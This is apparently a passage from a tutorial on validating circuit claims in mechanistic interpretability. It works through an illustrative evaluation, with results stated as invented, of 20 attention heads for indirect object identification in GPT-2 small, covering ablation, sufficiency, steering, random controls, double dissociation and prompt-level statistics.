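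The three S-inhibition heads show why the overlap score needs a closer look when overlap is low but the effect is high. Their precision would put them in the first row of the table and their recall would put them in the third, so it is more useful to compare them with the labelled heads that can affect the chosen token position. When a selection has low precision, most of its heads are unlabelled. Testing those heads individually and on ordinary text can help distinguish IOI heads missing from the labels from heads whose removal would damage almost any task.

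Low overlap combined with a small intervention effect is the strongest evidence against a method, provided that the test could have detected success. An evaluator can check this by running the same intervention on the labelled heads. If that also has little effect, the small effect of the selected heads is only weak evidence against the method's ranking.

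## A complete validation, worked through

Suppose a new attribution method produced the invented ranking from the earlier precision and recall example. Its top 20 heads are 12 of the 18 non-backup IOI heads, three backup name movers and five unlabeled heads. An evaluator wants to know whether GPT-2 small does the IOI task through these 20 heads. All results given for this ranking are invented for illustration, but most of the steps come from published protocols.

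### Stating the claim and what would refute it

The evaluator begins with a claim that experiments could contradict:

> GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object through these 20 heads, and does not need them for unrelated tasks.

"Identifies the indirect object" needs a definition that does not depend on the heads, such as preferring the name that appears only once. If it meant "whatever these heads do", no result could count against the claim. In its page on dependency order, Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging circuit claims, makes an independent definition a precondition for all later evidence.

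The evaluator should also list the assumptions that connect the experiments to the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers do this in a numbered section, test or stress the core assumptions, and explain how the conclusion would change if one failed. The three assumptions they name for IOI are that the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task, that patching does not activate dormant pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

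Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had such a section. However, the two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. In a smaller audit, one coder searched the main text of ten papers that Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately. None had such a section, although six partly discussed their assumptions. Neither audit gives a reliable rate for the field, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on that rate, because readers cannot interpret an ablation result without knowing what the researchers assumed.

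Before looking at any test data, the evaluator writes down a pass mark for each test and what the claim would lose by failing it. The "gap" is the difference between the model's results on ordinary and corrupted prompts:

| Test | Pass mark | What the claim loses if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the 18 non-backup heads at *k* = 20 | Higher than 95% of layer-matched draws | Support from earlier research |
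| Remove the 20 heads | At least half of the gap disappears, and the damage exceeds that from at least 96 of 100 random sets | The model's dependence on the heads |
| Keep the 20 heads and ablate the other 124 | At least 80% of the gap remains | "Through these 20 heads" |
| Steer at ordinary attention levels | Success exceeds that of at least 96 of 100 random sets | The heads' ability to redirect the answer |
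| Remove the 20 heads on an unrelated task | The extra loss, compared with random sets, is clearly below 10% of the gap | "Does not need them for unrelated tasks" |

The number 96 follows from a test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024). The test accepts a circuit as better than random if we can be 95% confident that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. A circuit that beat exactly 90% of them would win at least 95 of 100 comparisons about 6% of the time, but at least 96 only about 2% of the time.

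Setting thresholds in advance can eliminate many plausible ideas. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a pipeline called Predict-Intervene-Validate, in which researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data. In a demonstration on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their thresholds. The pipeline then tests predictions on newly trained networks, and the demonstration used 300 of these.

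An evaluator has only one GPT-2 small, so they have to test on new prompts instead of new networks. Running the method on retrained models, like the five that He and colleagues studied, could show whether it works on other models, but it could not confirm this list, which applies only to GPT-2 small.

### Separate prompts, overlap and stability

The evaluator divides the prompts into three sets: one for building the method, one for fixing remaining choices such as where to intervene, and one for a single final analysis. This split follows *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a study of whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on the computation that produced the answer.

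The method ranks the heads on prompts from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, and the evaluator chooses steering strengths on a second set of prompts. The final tests use ten new templates, with 50 prompts each and names that appear in neither earlier set. If the tests only put new names into old templates, a head that responds to one template's wording could look as important in the tests as it did in the ranking.

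The method passes the overlap test. It finds 12 of the 18 reference heads, while layer-matched draws contain 3.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The six heads it misses all belong to the early stages of the circuit, and include every duplicate token and previous token head.

Next, the evaluator checks how much the list depends on the sample of discovery prompts by ranking the heads on five separate samples. On average, two of the resulting top-20 lists share 17 heads. Sixteen heads are in all five lists, and the remaining four places in each list vary among 12 others. The evaluator can therefore be more confident in the 16 stable heads than in the other four in the original list.

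Seth and colleagues include stability among the six checks in their toolkit, CircuitKIT. The other five measure recovery under patching, recovery under ablation, robustness to rewording, improvement over random circuits, and transfer to a related task. Across six models and two tasks, their circuits from different samples had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80 to 0.92. But each circuit kept about 70% of the model's components, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.54, compared with about 0.08 for two random lists of 20 heads in GPT-2 small.

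Ties can also make a list of heads arbitrary. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) applies a checklist to a toy explanation of IOI. The explanation meets most of the criteria for a minimal circuit but fails two, because the search was not repeated from several random starting points and alternatives were not explored when two components were tied for removal. The equivalent for a head ranking is to report any heads whose scores are practically equal at the cutoff.

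### Removing the heads

GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 3.5 on the ordinary test prompts and 0.1 on the corrupted ones, which contain three unrelated names. When the evaluator replaces the 20 heads' outputs with their values on corrupted prompts, the logit difference falls to 1.2, a drop equal to 68% of the gap between the two prompt types. Replacing only the 18 heads with positive scores lowers it further, to 0.7, because the negative name movers still reduce the logit difference.

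The evaluator compares this with 100 layer-matched random sets of 20 unselected heads. The median set removes 14% of the gap and the most damaging removes 41%, so the selected heads do more damage than any of the 100. With mean values as the replacement, the selected heads remove 61% of the gap, again more than any random set.

How researchers draw the random sets affects how hard this test is. Khadka's random circuits scored 0.00 for faithfulness on all seven new behaviours. A few hundred edges drawn at random from more than 32,000 probably form few complete paths through the model, so almost any working circuit would beat them. Shi and colleagues build random circuits from complete paths between the input and the output, which makes them harder to beat. They draw some from the whole model and others only from outside the circuit being tested. Removing the docstring circuit did significantly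 more damage than removing random circuits from outside it, but the circuit failed the same test against random circuits from the whole model.

#### A ranking from scrambled answers

A comparison with random heads cannot show whether the ranking procedure tends to select influential heads regardless of the answer. A similar problem arose in Eftekharizadeh's study, where models answered multiple-choice questions after a hint that named a wrong option, and then explained their answers. In one model, changing an internal direction that encoded the hinted option affected the explanation more than changing a random direction with similar geometry. But changing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, which a comparison with random directions alone would not have shown.

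As a similar control for the head ranking, the evaluator reruns the method after swapping the two names in the logit difference on a random half of the discovery prompts. A head that consistently supports the right name now gets positive scores on some prompts and negative scores on others, and these cancel in the average. The top 20 heads in the scrambled ranking remove 22% of the gap on the test prompts, about a third of what the selected heads remove. Eftekharizadeh's rule requires the upper end of the 95% interval for this ratio to be below one half. The upper end here is 0.43, so the result passes.

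#### Intervals over prompts

Removing the heads lowers the logit difference by 2.3 on average. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 across the 500 prompts, the usual 95% interval is

$$2.3 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{500}} = 2.3 \pm 0.13$$

This treats the prompts as independent, but 50 of them share each template. If the average loss varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.45, the evaluator should treat the ten template averages as the observations:

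$$2.3 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{0.45}{\sqrt{10}} = 2.3 \pm 0.32$$

The loss is then between 58% and 77% of the gap, treating the gap as fixed. The whole interval is still above the pass mark of 50%. Adding ten templates would narrow the interval, but writing 500 more prompts for the same templates would hardly change it. The interval covers only variation in prompts, so the evaluator reports the spread across random sets separately.

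### Keeping only the selected heads

The opposite test fails. When the evaluator ablates the other 124 heads and leaves the MLPs intact, the logit difference is 0.6, so only 15% of the gap remains, below the pass mark of 80%.

The list still does better than 98 of 100 random sets, whose median is 2%, so it would pass a test that only compared it with random heads. Shi and colleagues separate that comparison from three stricter tests, which check whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it leaves no trace of the model's original performance, and whether every edge is needed. The published IOI circuit failed all three, but it was more faithful than random circuits, even those containing 90% of the model's edges. Being much better than random is evidence that a circuit contains something important, but the circuit can still be far from complete.

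The missing early heads probably explain the failure. Without the duplicate token and previous token heads, the selected heads receive little information about which name appeared twice. When the evaluator adds those five heads to the list, the circuit recovers 82% of the gap.

The list of 25 heads is a new hypothesis that must be tested on new prompts before it can be reported as validated. The method did not find the extra heads; the evaluator chose them from the published labels after seeing the failure, using the prompts reserved for the final test. Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, researchers may not substitute a different procedure after a failed final test and try again on the same data, since repeated attempts will eventually produce a pass.

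Testing only removal would have hidden the problem, and Shi and colleagues give another reason not to rely on removal alone. When they removed edges by substituting values from corrupted prompts, removing all of the model's edges did less damage than removing only the circuit's, for both IOI and greater-than. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, especially with corrupted values.

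### Steering over several strengths

The evaluator now tries to make the model prefer "John" by adding a bias toward the first "John", and away from "Mary", to the heads' attention at the last position. Only the 18 heads with positive scores receive the bias, because copying "John" through the negative name movers would lower its logit. The table shows how often "John" then has a higher logit than "Mary":

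| Strength | Selected heads | Random sets, mean | Random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 14% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 46% | 5% | 17% |
| 4 | 88% | 9% | 35% |

To find the ordinary range, the evaluator uses sentences in which "Mary" is the repeated name and "John" is the right answer. On these sentences, the selected heads attend to "John" about as much as they do when steered at strength 2. At that strength, steering the selected heads has a much larger effect than steering any of the random sets, so the steering test passes. The 88% at strength 4 shows only the effect of an unusually strong intervention.

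At strength 2, the same bias moves 0.30 of the attention in the average selected head but only 0.08 in the average random head, because random heads attend little to names. This difference could explain part of the selected heads' advantage. The evaluator therefore increases the bias for the random sets until it also moves 0.30 of the attention in their average head. The highest success rate among the random sets is then 28%, still below the selected heads' 46%.

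Eftekharizadeh recommends measuring edit sizes for this reason. In that study, one model passed the test for a specific effect, but the edits were larger along the tested direction than along the controls, which made the pass hard to interpret.

### A control task and double dissociation

The model may depend on these heads for IOI only because it depends on them for almost everything. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* describes this as the problem of bottleneck components, which many computations pass through. Removing one harms all of those computations, although the component implements none of them in particular.

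The control task is subject–verb agreement. After "The author near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "is" to "are". The task involves no names, so the claim predicts that removing the IOI heads will have almost no effect. The evaluator also uses the method to rank heads for the control task, and removes the top 20 from that list:

| Heads removed | Share of the gap lost on IOI | Share of the gap lost on subject–verb agreement |
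|---|---|---|
| 20 IOI heads | 68% | 7% |
| Random sets matched to the IOI heads (mean) | 15% | 5% |
| 20 agreement heads | 11% | 54% |

On its own, the first row could also mean that subject–verb agreement is hard to disrupt whichever heads one removes. The last row rules this out, because removing the agreement heads eliminates more than half of the gap. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

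A claim of no effect needs a precise measurement. Intervening on the IOI heads lowered performance on the control task by two percentage points more than intervening on random heads did. If the 95% interval for this difference runs from −2 to 6 points, it lies below the limit of 10 and the test passes. With few prompts, the interval might run from −15 to 19. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the test would fail because a large effect would still be possible. Two of Shi and colleagues' stricter tests pass a circuit when they find no significant difference. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how often those tests miss a real difference.

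A closer control task would be more demanding but harder to choose. Copying the only name in a sentence should involve the name movers, so damage to that task would not contradict the claim. The same task would be a suitable control for the S-inhibition heads, because the sentence has no second name to suppress.

For the published IOI circuit, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* compares three circuits across four tasks and finds evidence for only one of the 12 combinations. That entry is wrong, because it reports 87% as the loss from removing the circuit, when 87% was the share of the logit difference that the circuit retained on its own. Given this error and the lack of a named author on the framework's pages, its questions are more useful than its verdicts.

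### What remains of the claim

Four of the five tests passed, but the failed one contradicts a central part of the original sentence. The evaluator has to replace it with something narrower:

> Replacing the outputs of these 20 heads with values from three-name sentences removes most of GPT-2 small's preference for the indirect object on ten new templates. Replacing the outputs of other heads in the same layers reduces that preference much less, and replacing those of these 20 has little effect on subject–verb agreement. The 20 heads cannot do the task without other heads.

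The evaluator can add that steering 18 of the heads at ordinary attention levels reversed the model's preference on 46% of prompts. The evaluator must remove the claim that "GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object through these 20 heads", and must also remove the phrase "unrelated tasks" because the evaluation included only one unrelated task.

The new version specifies the intervention and the prompts because either could change the result. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests explanations of a model of the fly's visual system, found that effect sizes depended on the intervention and that the circuits meeting its criteria varied between trained copies of the model. It recommends stating the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained solution for which a claim holds.

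Mechanistic Validity distinguishes five kinds of validity, which help show what the experiments have not covered. Construct validity concerns whether the claim has a clear subject, internal validity whether interventions support it, and external validity whether the effects extend to other conditions. Measurement validity concerns whether the scores are reliable, and interpretive validity whether the evidence justifies the explanation. The evaluator has evidence on construct validity, internal validity and the reliability of the scores, but has tested only one model and used only sentences built from templates.

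The evaluator has no new evidence about how the heads work together. The overlap with published labels suggests roles for 12 of them, but removing or steering the whole group does not test any single head's role. Claiming that the heads implement a particular algorithm would require further experiments, perhaps guided by the axioms that *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes for this purpose.

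Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* also ranks claims in tiers, from "proposed" to "validated", and states that no published interpretability paper has reached the top tier. For this example, the tiers are less informative than a list of passed and failed tests. A claim with evidence of necessity is "causally suggestive", and the next tier requires both sufficiency and specificity, so the claim about the 20 heads would stay "causally suggestive" despite the successful control task.

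### When compute is short

The random controls take almost all the compute. Removing the selected heads on 500 prompts takes 500 runs of the model, and repeating this for 100 random sets takes another 50,000. Finding the heads can take little compute by comparison. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues ran five discovery methods, each with two ablation checks, in 25 to 140 seconds, though ACDC took 55 minutes.

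Shi and colleagues' standard requires at least 29 random sets. With exactly 29, the selected heads must do more damage than every random set. Testing the random sets and the selected heads on 200 prompts takes 6,000 runs. With fewer than 29 random sets, no effect would be large enough to meet the standard.

The number of prompts should depend on how close the result is to its pass mark. By He and colleagues' inverse-square rule, a true loss of 59% would need about four times as many prompts as a true loss of 68%, because it is half as far from the 50% mark. Their sequential test also allows early stopping, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary interval and stopping when it clears the mark would increase the risk of a false claim.

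Fixing the pass marks and separating the prompts take almost no compute, so even an evaluator with a small compute budget can do both. The next priority is to remove the selected heads and compare the damage with that from removing each of 29 matched random sets, because without this comparison there is little evidence that the model depends on these heads more than on others. Keeping only the selected heads takes just one more set of runs if the pass mark is absolute, and in this validation that test revealed the most serious problem. The control task comes next. An evaluator can postpone steering unless the claim concerns control, and can skip the overlap test if no trustworthy labels exist.

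Overlap is quick to compute when labels exist, but it should be measured on the same components as the ablation results. In Seth and colleagues' IOI comparison, contextual decomposition scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the two ablation checks, yet its top 15 components included none of the 15 reference heads. They present this as a faithful circuit that differs from the published one, but the ablation checks used a circuit containing about 70% of the model's components, while the overlap score used only the top 15. Twelve of those 15 were MLPs, which left only three places for heads, so recall could not have exceeded 0.20.

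### Validation for steering alone

Researchers disagree about how much of this validation is necessary when the goal is practical. Lin and Liu discuss the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, and reply that their requirements apply only to papers that use causal language. This division is reasonable, although "steering these heads changes the answer" is also a causal claim, about the intervention rather than the unmodified model.

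Good scores on mechanistic tests do not guarantee practical success either. Seth and colleagues used ten scoring methods to decide which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove, then measured how accurately the remaining model answered yes-or-no questions. Methods whose circuits scored higher on patching tended to preserve less accuracy (a correlation of −0.78). This correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and its sign changed on other tasks, but it is still a good reason to measure the practical result directly.

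A steering method therefore needs to work on new prompts without unacceptable side effects, but it does not need to match published labels or find a sufficient set of heads. If its developers say that it works because of the heads they chose, they also need random controls. Seth and colleagues showed why when they fine-tuned only the 30% of a model that a circuit marked as important. This did far less harm to general language modelling than fine-tuning everything, but so did fine-tuning a random 30%. Across 16 comparisons, the circuit and random selections were almost equally accurate on the task.

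The stricter standard matters when someone uses the heads to explain the model, for example to predict its behavior on untested prompts.

### Questions for judging someone else's validation

- What exactly do the researchers claim, and which result would have contradicted it?
- Did they fix the labels, the cutoff and the pass marks before they saw the test results?
- Do the test prompts use new templates, or only new names in old ones?
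- How many random sets did they use, and did they match them by layer?
- Did they both remove the selected heads and test them with the other heads ablated?
- Does the main comparison hold with a second type of ablation?
- Did they show that removing the heads leaves another task intact, and that removing different heads can damage that task?
- If they steered the heads, was the effect clear at ordinary attention levels and with edits of equal size in the random heads?
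- Which part of the claim did they drop when a test failed?
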